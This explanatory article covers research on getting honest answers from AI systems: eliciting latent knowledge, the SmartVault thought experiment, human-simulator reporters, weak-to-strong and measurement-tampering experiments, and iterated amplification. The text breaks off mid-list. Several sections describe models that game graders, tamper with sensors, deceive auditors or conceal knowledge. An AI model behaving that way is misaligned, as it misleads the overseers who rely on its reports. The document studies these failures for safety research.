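# Iterated amplification and imitative generalisation as approaches to honest question-answering from AI systems

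## The problem of answers that people cannot check

Iterated amplification and imitative generalisation are two proposals for training AI systems to answer questions honestly when the people who ask cannot check the answers. Both respond to the way ordinary machine learning pushes a model towards answers that people accept. Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which means they give it examples and adjust its numerical parameters in small steps to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the outputs the developers wanted. For a question-answering system, the wanted outputs are mostly answers that people wrote or approved. As long as people judge correctly, training on these answers pushes the model towards true ones.

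When people cannot check a model's answers, they may not be able to tell whether it has learned a *gaming policy*, a way of answering that scores well in training because graders accept the answers, rather than because the answers report what the model's information supports. Nobody would notice this on easy questions, but on hard ones the model could have the information people need and still output something else. Researchers call information *latent knowledge* when the model uses it to make predictions but does not show it in its ordinary output. The problem of getting it out is called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

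### The SmartVault

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that its owners do not know how to operate them well, so an AI system operates them instead. The owners can watch the room where the diamond is kept through a camera.

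The core of the system is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate these forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

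This design does not require anyone to understand a plan, which is both its appeal and its weakness. The search selects plans whose footage looks good to the raters. A plan that stops a thief produces such footage, but so does one that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture, and the raters cannot tell these plans apart.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan could get around any given set, and partly because the owners would have to keep competing with their own security system. A guard sent in to look would be one more sensor, and a plan could incapacitate the guard and forge the written report.

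They could instead ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Suppose a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, and the predictor correctly works out that the thief will leave with the real one while the camera still shows a diamond. Something in the predictor's computation then has to represent the swap. The developers therefore attach a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, and train it to answer questions in ordinary language. The reporter shares all the computation that the predictor uses to work out what will happen. If it answers that the diamond is gone, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

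### Training on the questions people can answer

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions with known answers, but there are none for the cases that matter most, because people watching the footage would often answer wrongly. The baseline strategy in the 2021 report therefore uses only easy cases. A weak AI system runs the vault, with action sequences simple enough that people can follow everything from the video and the list of actions. It occasionally tampers with a sensor, but so clumsily that any viewer notices. People answer questions about these scenes where they feel confident, and the developers train the reporter on the answers, hoping it will keep answering honestly once a much stronger system runs the vault.

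This hope has some basis, because the predictor has already worked out the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions about it may well be to translate those results into words.

The baseline lacks the usual statistical guarantee. Data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) when every example comes from the same probability distribution and no example affects which others turn up. If the training cases and the later cases together are i.i.d., a developer can hold some examples back, measure the error on them, and expect roughly the same error in use. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. The baseline has one built in, because its training questions were chosen because people can answer them. Testing the reporter on held-out training questions therefore measures only its error on easy questions.

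*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a weather example to show how a shift can make two systems that answered alike start to answer differently. An AI system answers questions about the weather using one station's measurements. Then the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from that day on. Before the jam, a system that had learned to repeat the gauge and one that had learned to estimate the wind would have given nearly the same answers. Afterwards, the first keeps answering "no wind", while the second uses the other measurements and how windy the place generally is.

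### Two reporters with the same score

To show that something similar could happen in the vault, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities for any given values of the variables pointing to it. Together, the rules determine the probability of every combination of values.

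The predictor sets the footage from before the vault acts (v₁) and the vault's actions (a) to their actual values. It then computes the joint probabilities of all the other variables in its net and reads off a forecast of the footage afterwards (v₂). Some of these variables may be very fine-grained, such as the voltage on a wire, and others very coarse. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because a thief is going to interfere with the camera, the interference is represented somewhere in these joint probabilities.

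The people who write the training answers also have a Bayes net, with their own variables, such as where the diamond is. They see v₁, a and v₂, work out the probability of each setting of their variables, and answer each question from the variables it concerns.

One reporter that training might produce is the *direct translator*, which is the one the developers want. It computes each variable in the human net from some of the predictor's variables. Suppose the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with the possible values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and sets the human variable to the value that covers that point. It then answers from the human variables as a person would, without giving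 any special role to how things look on camera.

The other reporter is the *human simulator*, the main example of a gaming policy. It takes only v₁, a and the forecast of v₂ from the predictor and ignores everything else the predictor has computed. Then it runs the human inference on them. An earlier post that anticipates the Bayes-net case, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, has a compact formula for what this comes to:

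HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what a person observes, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what a person would observe if s happened. An idealised person considers every course of events that would have produced exactly these observations, weighs each by its plausibility, and answers from the result. The simulator does the same computation with the predicted footage and the actions in place of ω. An event that leaves no trace a person would notice cannot affect the answer.

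Put the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" to both reporters in three situations:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails and the diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake that no viewer could detect | A diamond | No | Yes |

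The footage is identical in the first and third rows, so the simulator has to give the same answer to both. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs like this to distinguish the reporters. But only the first two rows can appear in the baseline's training set with a correct label. The reporters agree on those rows and on every other question that people answered correctly and confidently. The loss depends only on the answers, so it is the same for both reporters.

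This equal-loss argument shows that a low loss gives no reason to think gradient descent has found the translator, but it does not show that gradient descent will find the simulator. Experiments are needed to determine which of them training tends to find in real systems, and researchers have since tested whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

An obvious objection is that real neural networks don't do tidy inference on a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but reply that a network that does so only needs to be possible. They want a training strategy that works however the predictor works internally, and a strategy that fails in a simple, coherent case doesn't meet that aim. They also expect a messy network to do something like this inference some of the time, and see no reason why the mess would make honesty easier to train. The first reply is sound given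 their aim, but it is less clear how much such a case should worry a developer who would accept a method that usually works. The second reply is, as they acknowledge, a guess.

The same report gives a more concrete version of the vault example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of a short list of objects that grow, flicker or drift in characteristic ways. Suppose they ask how probable it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that makes up the object and adds the probabilities of all the predicted histories that contain this pattern at that place and time. The simulator turns each predicted history into block totals, works out what a person would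 infer from them, and averages over the histories. Both policies are short programs in this version, and they clearly compute different things.

Researchers have also extended the distinction from toy examples to language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training language models under oversight of varying quality. It still uses the two reporters to describe the problem it addresses, which is that a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs fit what the evaluator can observe.

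### What labelling errors do

So far the labels have been perfect. Suppose instead that people label 10,000 questions and get five wrong because they regularly miss the same lighting trick. The direct translator reports what the predictor's variables show, so it disagrees with five labels. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, so it has the lower loss. Random errors matter less, because no reporter can predict them.

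The same imbalance can arise even when every label is correct. Many different sentences can answer a question correctly, and a reporter that has to match the labels word for word must guess which one a person would have written. As noted in a comment on the post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, guessing well requires a fairly good model of how people think, so a loss that rewards exact imitation tends to favour the simulator.

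One remedy is to grade more leniently. Discussion of another post, *a problem and three ideas*, suggests that the two policies need exactly equal losses, and that the most likely way to achieve this is to compare answers in pairs and judge only when the comparison is clear-cut. In the procedure Christiano and colleagues describe, each answer A is compared with a generated alternative A′. A gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise, so an honest answer should almost never be penalised. The scheme handles probabilities badly, though. If the diamond does stay in the room, it is unclear whether a reporter that put the chance at 10% was unambiguously worse than one that put it at 90%. Christiano and colleagues suggest that drawing many samples from the model could help with this. They also propose training an AI critic to point out how a human label might be wrong,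 and identifying the few examples that tip training towards the simulator, so that people can recheck or discard them.

Researchers disagree about how much errors in the labels matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same problem earlier, expected that for powerful systems the best way to predict the labels would always involve modelling the person who pressed the button. Christiano and colleagues treat errors as secondary. They argue that if a training method favoured the direct translator on perfect data, it would still favour it with a small number of errors, so it makes sense to find such a method first and then see how much error it tolerates. A method that needed only 10,000 examples could clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, but one that needed a billion would require labels of a quality that people rarely achieve. The argument is sound, but it depends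 on a method that they did not have.

Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem for each half of this worry. They describe the world, the AI system and the evaluator as variables in a causal diagram, and call a system "robustly capable" if it does as well as possible on its training objective under every distribution shift. Their first result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, then every robustly capable system is a simulator of the evaluator. Their second result covers an evaluator who is right throughout training but would be wrong somewhere outside it. In that case, training may still produce the simulator if the training method does not favour some systems over others among those that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

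Their example is a system that judges whether computer code is correct, trained on labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would conclude" are both optimal on the training snippets, but they give different answers when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

The paper's results are more limited than the word "impossibility" in its title may suggest. The second theorem shows that a bad outcome can happen but does not estimate how often, and it applies only to methods that are indifferent between capable systems. It does not cover methods that look at a model's internals or favour some kinds of computation over others. The first theorem is stronger, but it concerns systems that perform optimally under every shift, and no actual system does that.

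### What counts as a dishonest answer

In everyday speech a dishonest person means to deceive. Nothing in the SmartVault argument needs such an intention, so the word has to mean something else here. Friedl and colleagues separate honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it gives the value that the system's own model of the world rates as most probable. In symbols, y is an honest answer to a question about Y if

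Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′,

with the probabilities taken from the system's model. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% record and repeats their call on the day they get it wrong has been honest and has not been truthful.

That definition works well when the system and the questioner share one set of variables, as the theorems assume. Christiano and colleagues don't make that assumption, and they use three tests instead of a formal definition of what a model knows. First, the model has to understand the question. They count this as shown if it can predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions about the terms involved. Second, the answer has to be unambiguously wrong about something concrete. Third, the model has to have had the information to do better.

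The last test needs care because a predictor that overlooked both the thief and the fake would also forecast a diamond on camera, and would be right by luck. A reporter attached to it that answered "yes, it's still there" would be mistaken, not dishonest. To rule such cases out, Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the model's computation that reliably correlates with the fact in question and helps the model reach a low loss because of that correlation. They admit that they cannot test for this in an arbitrary model, and leave the final verdict to human judgment. This limitation hardly matters for the failures they describe, since the human simulator gives wrong answers to very plain questions even when the predictor has fully represented the theft.

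A dishonest answer, then, is an unambiguously wrong answer to a plain question from a model that has the information to do better.

The definition excludes questions that human concepts are too vague to settle. Suppose an AI system assembles a strawberry from raw atoms and is asked whether it is really a strawberry. People have no settled view about which arrangements of atoms count, so neither answer is a lie. Similarly, owners who believe in miasma, the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease, might ask a system that models viruses whether there was miasma at the party. Some replies would be more helpful than others, but the owners' concept is too vague to make any of them unambiguously wrong. The diamond example also has unclear cases, since a thief who swaps the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years has committed a much less clear-cut robbery than one who runs off with it.

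The questions that remain in scope are mostly about why things look the way they do. If someone has replaced a chair with an identical one, people can argue about whether it is "the same chair", but the answer "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is false under any interpretation.

Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to this narrow class of questions might be enough for safety, because if AI systems reliably keep people safe, people can take their time over the harder questions. They acknowledge that narrow honesty would not reveal some kinds of manipulation, such as an advertisement designed to change a viewer's values five years later without anything looking wrong along the way. They hope to handle such manipulation by other means but have only a rough idea of how.

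### Cost, penalties and the two proposals

Teams of experts might solve the problem by studying every plan before the vault acts on it, but this would be slow. The 2021 report rules out such procedures by requiring *competitiveness*, which compares an honest system with what the report calls the unaligned benchmark, the model that developers would have built had they not cared about honest answers. The honest system should need a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do about as well at the original task when nobody is asking it questions. Ideally, the extra computation and time it needs would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own requirements. The reason for requiring competitiveness is that if honest systems are more expensive, somebody will probably deploy the cheaper alternative.

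Within that budget, developers could break the tie between the two reporters with a *regulariser*, a penalty added to the training objective to favour one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. They would then minimise L + R, where L is the loss on the answers and R is the penalty. If L is the same for the translator and the simulator, training favours whichever has the lower R, so the difficulty is finding an R that is reliably lower for the translator. Christiano and colleagues test several candidates on paper, with mixed results.

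The other way, which both proposals take, is to change the labels so that the training set includes cases that a simulator of ordinary, unaided people would get wrong. In iterated amplification, people still provide the labels, but they can put sub-questions to copies of the current model, so they can confidently answer some questions that the baseline would have had to leave out. Imitative generalisation first searches for a description of the world that would let people predict the data well, then trains a model on the answers people give when they have this description.

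## Whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones

Iterated amplification and imitative generalisation both require extra work to get better labels. That work would be unnecessary if a model trained to answer checkable questions honestly also answered uncheckable ones honestly. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, wrote in his 2021 post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that many people seemed to be counting on this. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, his impression was that a large share of the optimists expected to find a way to make capable enough models generalise like this.

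### The 2021 posts

Christiano's post describes a strategy of training one system both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. As in the SmartVault baseline, the training questions are all easy. He wanted the system to report everything it uses to do its task well. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger, and if it inferred the merger from long talks between executives, it should mention the talks too.

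He distinguished two policies that this training might produce. The *intended policy* answers as honestly as it can, as the direct translator does. The *instrumental policy* is a gaming policy, so its answers get worse wherever people can't tell good answers from bad ones. Changing the loss function doesn't remove the problem, since a policy could game the new one too.

As with the baseline reporter, the hope is that translation is the natural thing for the system to learn. But a system whose task already involves predicting people could reuse that ability to get a low loss without translating, whereas it may have to learn to translate from scratch. This worry applies directly to language models, which learn by predicting what people write.

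Christiano proposed a way to test this in a second post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Suppose a model has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Its supervisors speak only English. They can check its answers about French grammar against a textbook and its answers about word meanings against a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about a speaker's tone. They train it on the first two kinds of question and then ask about tone. Bilingual speakers, whose judgments about tone were not used in training, grade those answers.

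| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained, in one version |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Not trained |

This design separates honesty from ability because the model needs some grasp of tone to predict French sentences well. Bad answers about tone would therefore suggest that it is failing to report what it has learned. Christiano wanted only three to five categories because he thought the real problem has about that many: questions people answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those that only a very thorough analysis gets right, and those people never get right.

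He guessed that the plain version would fail, and that training for plausibility would help. Someone who can't judge the tone of a French sentence can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether its author is angry or sad. Supervisors can penalise answers like that. They can also ask about the same construction in several contexts and penalise inconsistent answers. Models that avoid these penalties either answer honestly or make things up very convincingly. Since they already have to answer honestly about grammar and word meanings, honesty about tone might be the easiest thing to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

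A critic in the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put more than 80% on a negative result. The critic expected plausibility training to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which would hide the problem. The critic argued that a coherent model could fit such training however often it was wrong. The reply was that staying coherent under every check takes a lot of work and requires understanding what people mean by their words, and that few policies would therefore pass. The critic's point about fit is hard to deny, but it leaves open which policy is easiest to learn, which the experiment was meant to test.

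They did agree that a negative result would count against the hope that honesty generalises, but not against methods such as amplification, which help people supervise more of the questions.

Christiano also warned against reading too much into a positive result. He didn't expect the instrumental policy to appear in systems like GPT-3, so good generalisation there would mostly rule out more mundane failures. The text such models learn from also contains many honest explanations of French and little convincing nonsense about it, which might make honesty easier to learn than on questions no human can answer. He suggested repeating the test on a system that plays Go or StarCraft and has to explain the game.

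### Weak supervisors and strong students

OpenAI researchers ran a related experiment two years later. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of a system too capable for people to supervise. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on the results, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

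PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on labels from the small model, the supervisor, and the ceiling model is a copy of the large model trained on correct labels. In one experiment with images, the supervisor classified 56.6% correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%.

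The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. The third task used data from ChatGPT's training to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and PGR was usually around 10%.

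This setup can distinguish something like a direct translator from something like a simulator, because a student that simulates its supervisor repeats the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found some evidence of simulation. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when the gap in size was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives bounds on the strong model's error and likewise concludes that the model should not be trained for too long on weak labels. However, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging and somewhat surprising.

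A regulariser reduced the copying. It rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the label:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The student's prediction is f(x), the supervisor's label is f_w(x), and f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. The weight α rises early in training to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training with this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

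However, these students were unlikely to be good at simulating their supervisors, because they had learned from human writing and not from the outputs of small models. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting people. Burns and colleagues name this as a major difference between their setup and the real problem, and they tested it in an appendix by making simulation trivial. They added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt ("I think this is correct", for example) and asked for the student's own answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term it was 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks, and it varied a lot between tasks.

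This appendix matters more to the case for amplification and imitative generalisation than the main results do. It suggests that students did well partly because simulating the supervisor was hard. The test is extreme, since copying a word from the prompt is much easier than working out what a person would believe. The labels also contained errors that the student could predict, so copying got a lower loss than telling the truth. This need not happen when people label only the questions they are sure of.

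Another appendix comes closer to that case. The researchers trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only and tested them on hard ones, rated 2,000 or more on the Elo scale. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had without this training, or slightly worse, though they improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often performed well, but accuracy generally rose as the researchers added harder ones. These results show that correct labels don't guarantee good generalisation. Whether any model was simulating a person remains unclear, because a wrong move in a hard puzzle could simply mean that the model didn't find the right one.

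### Quirky models and tampered measurements

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, and to follow a particular mistaken rule when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, a Bob prompt makes the model accept a sum only if it equals the true sum with its first digit increased by one. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

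The researchers then trained *probes* to find the right answer inside the models. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input and output a score for how likely a statement is to be true. In the hardest test, they trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied it to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They graded the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from the untruthful baseline of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. When the name changed but the questions didn't get harder, the best result was 89% of the way.

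A probe trained on Alice prompts might learn to detect whether a statement is true or to predict what the model is about to output. The two give the same answers when Alice is in the prompt, just as the translator and the simulator do on easy questions, but they give different answers on Bob prompts. There, probes on the middle layers mostly matched the truth, while some on later layers matched the model's output. The experiment can therefore distinguish a reporter that tracks the truth from one that tracks a systematic error. However, Bob's rules are a crude substitute for human misconceptions, and the probe's training labels did not come from anyone who would have erred on the hard questions.

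It is also unclear how latent the knowledge was, because the models had learned to answer hard questions correctly whenever the prompt named Alice. Their training had therefore already connected the truth to an output. Mallen and colleagues consider it an advantage that they trained the knowledge in, since they want to imitate a capable model whose output people can't trust. But a predictor trained only to forecast camera footage might not have had to store its information in a form that a simple probe can read.

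*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes an experimental version of the SmartVault. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector changes the code that reports the shine and the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. All three measurements still indicate that the diamond is in the vault.

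The training data consist of 5,000 trusted programs, on which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs all three measurements are positive and the diamond is safe, and in 10% all three are positive but the diamond is gone. A model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to make it detect whether the diamond is safe without ever giving it the true answer for an untrusted program.

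The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen safe diamond higher than a randomly chosen fake. A detector that only predicted the measurements, and predicted them perfectly, would have to rate both alike and would score 0.5. Of the three 2023 projects, this one most closely reproduces the SmartVault's hidden theft, and it distinguishes a detector that tracks the diamond from one that tracks appearances. Roger and colleagues report methods that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fall short of the best possible performance.

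Predicting three printed lines is not the same as simulating a person, though, and the researchers wrote the tampering themselves instead of letting a system discover it. Another of their datasets consists of stories with an auditor who can be fooled. In these stories, an AI system has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditor instead. GPT-4 wrote the stories and determined both what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the "truth" in this dataset is GPT-4's judgment.

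### Training without human labels

If models go wrong by imitating human mistakes, developers could try leaving out the human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned models on labels that the models had generated themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

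Each yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ. The sum is high when the model can predict each label confidently from the others, which should happen if the labels all follow a single concept that the model has learned. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without it, giving every example the same label would score well. α sets the balance between the two terms.

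The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, assigns the label that the model rates most probable given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises, and may keep it even if the score falls, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

Training a model on its own labels worked about as well as training it on correct labels, both for judging mathematical solutions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A more informative test used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. Five human annotators identified the man's post 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels did so 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels.

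A simulator of those annotators would have done worse, so the method recovered something they couldn't supply. It could still have found a different simulator, because "what most people would say" is also a consistent way to label questions, and a model trained on human text could easily have learned it. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that the search doesn't settle on popular errors, but people have already identified and corrected those particular errors.

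Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a task where they expected it to fail, choosing the better of two poems when "better" secretly meant the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than chance. The method recovers the model's existing interpretation of a question. A model might interpret a question about the diamond in the vault as being about the diamond itself or about what a viewer would conclude, and both interpretations allow perfectly coherent answers.

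*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of methods like this one. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each set of answers before anyone has checked them, and shows that self-improvement succeeds when this prior approximates the process that generates the data well. The original difficulty remains for questions that people can't check, because it is unclear whether the prior favours true answers or the ones people would give.

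### Models made dishonest on purpose

Other recent experiments start with a model that already conceals something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then tested ways of helping an auditor model guess the secret. They got the best results by writing the first words of a reply and letting the model with the secret continue. Training the models to deny the knowledge had evidently not made it hard to extract.

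*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., Anthropic, 2025) compared remedies on a varied set of models that state things they believe to be false. The most effective were fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompting the model to be honest. This is some of the more direct evidence for the optimists, because the training data were not specific to the lies tested. It may be weaker evidence about the human simulator. A simulator that is prompted to be honest predicts what a person would regard as the honest answer, and in the vault example that person still believes the diamond is there.

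### Why the answers have to be known

All these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that progress could not be measured on questions that human experts can't answer. Researchers therefore imitate such questions by withholding known answers from the model or its supervisor. The 80% on blog posts is meaningful only because the bloggers had stated their gender. If nobody could find out whether a theft had happened, a translator and a simulator would give different answers, and the researchers could not tell which was correct.

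The results apply to the real problem only if models respond to questions that nobody can answer as they do to questions whose answers researchers have hidden. Christiano raised this doubt about his own proposal, but it didn't worry him much. He thought experiments could reveal what makes honesty carry over from one kind of question to another, and that researchers could then judge whether the questions people can't answer differ in any way that matters. The appendix on copying identifies one likely factor, how easily a model can simulate its supervisor, and the real case looks worse on that factor than most of the experiments.

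## How iterated amplification trains a model on decomposed questions

The experiments so far give developers little assurance that honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones. Iterated amplification is meant to make developers less dependent on this by giving people enough help to label the harder questions themselves. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that are too large for one person to do or judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A planner who has no idea which design is better overall can still ask what each would cost, which passengers it would serve badly and what might go wrong, and then weigh the answers.

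People give this help only during training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a paper on how people can check a model's claims, describes iterated amplification as a way to build a training signal. It contrasts this with deployment, where a user often has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

### The loop

Call the person H and the model X. *Amplification* makes an overseer more capable by letting them put sub-questions to copies of the current model, and Amplify(H, X) stands for H working with these copies. *Distillation* trains a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower process, which here is Amplify(H, X). In pseudocode:

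```
X ← a model with random parameters
repeat:
    pick a question Q
    for i = 1 to k:
        H writes a sub-question Qᵢ that would help with Q
        a copy of X answers it: Aᵢ ← X(Qᵢ)
    H reads the sub-answers and writes an answer A
    train X to output A when given Q
```

The last line is the distillation step, and the lines between "pick a question" and it are the amplification step.

Suppose the question is whether Mozart or Schubert lived longer, and H has time for only one small step per question, such as a subtraction or a comparison. Suppose also that X has already learned from H to give people's dates of birth and death.

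In the first round, H takes the question "How old was Mozart when he died?" and asks X for his birth and death dates. X gives January 1756 and December 1791, and H subtracts and writes 35. For Schubert, the dates are January 1797 and November 1828, so H writes 31. The developers train X on these answers and many like them until it can give an age directly.

In the second round, H takes the original question and asks X for both ages. X now gives each age in one step, 35 and 31. H compares them and writes "Mozart". After training on enough comparisons like this one, X can answer the original question without help. The second round would have failed without the first, because X could not have given the ages.

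In practice the rounds overlap. X starts by answering at random, so at first H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, and H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to copy in turn. Throughout training, Amplify(H, X) can answer slightly harder questions than X can alone.

The developers discard the sub-questions after using them to produce a label, so X doesn't have to learn the steps that H took and may reach the answer in a completely different way. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei wanted this flexibility because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The drawback for honesty is that a user who later puts a question to X gets only the final answer, whereas H could inspect every sub-answer behind a training label.

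OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, states its two assumptions. A person given a piece of a task must be able to identify clear smaller parts of it, and a person must be able to do very small instances of the task unaided. In the paper's example, a person splits the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest subtasks are questions such as whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

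If both assumptions hold, the loop can in principle train X to match a very large team of people. Suppose H always asks two sub-questions and distillation is perfect. After one round, X answers as H would alone. After two, it answers as H would with two helpers, or as a team of three. After n rounds, it answers as a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people would. That is 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than a billion after thirty, although H works with only two copies of X at a time.

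### A person who consults copies of themselves

The idealised limit of this process is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's post *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end:

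HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put questions to HCH

Nobody could build this, because reaching the limit would take infinitely many rounds of training. A comment on the post explains that when a real prediction algorithm takes the machine's place, each stage needs its own round. The first stage learns to predict what the person would say, and each later stage is trained on the stage before it.

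HCH is still a useful description of the training's goal. The loop changes X whenever X's answers differ from those H would give with X's help. It would not change a model that already gave those answers, and HCH is defined by this property. Researchers can therefore ask whether HCH would give good answers without first settling how well a neural network could imitate it. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgment, but said it had plenty of problems.

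Researchers also use HCH to argue that the method isn't limited by the ability of a single person. For example, Hugh might be asked whether the player to move can force a win in a board game that always ends within a fixed number of moves. He can ask his copies the same question about each position one move away, and they can do the same until they reach finished games, where the winner is obvious. Each copy does almost no work, but the whole tree plays the game perfectly. More generally, if Hugh is an algorithm that takes only quick steps, the tree can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

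Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can solve every problem in PSPACE. If they are right, no model of practical size could match HCH on all of these problems, so training would produce only an approximation of HCH. A proof that HCH is honest would not show that the approximation is honest too.

### Honesty by induction

The argument that iterated amplification produces honest models has the form of a mathematical induction. Let X₀ be the first model and let Xₙ₊₁ be the model that results from distilling Amplify(H, Xₙ). The premises are:

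1. X₀ is honest.
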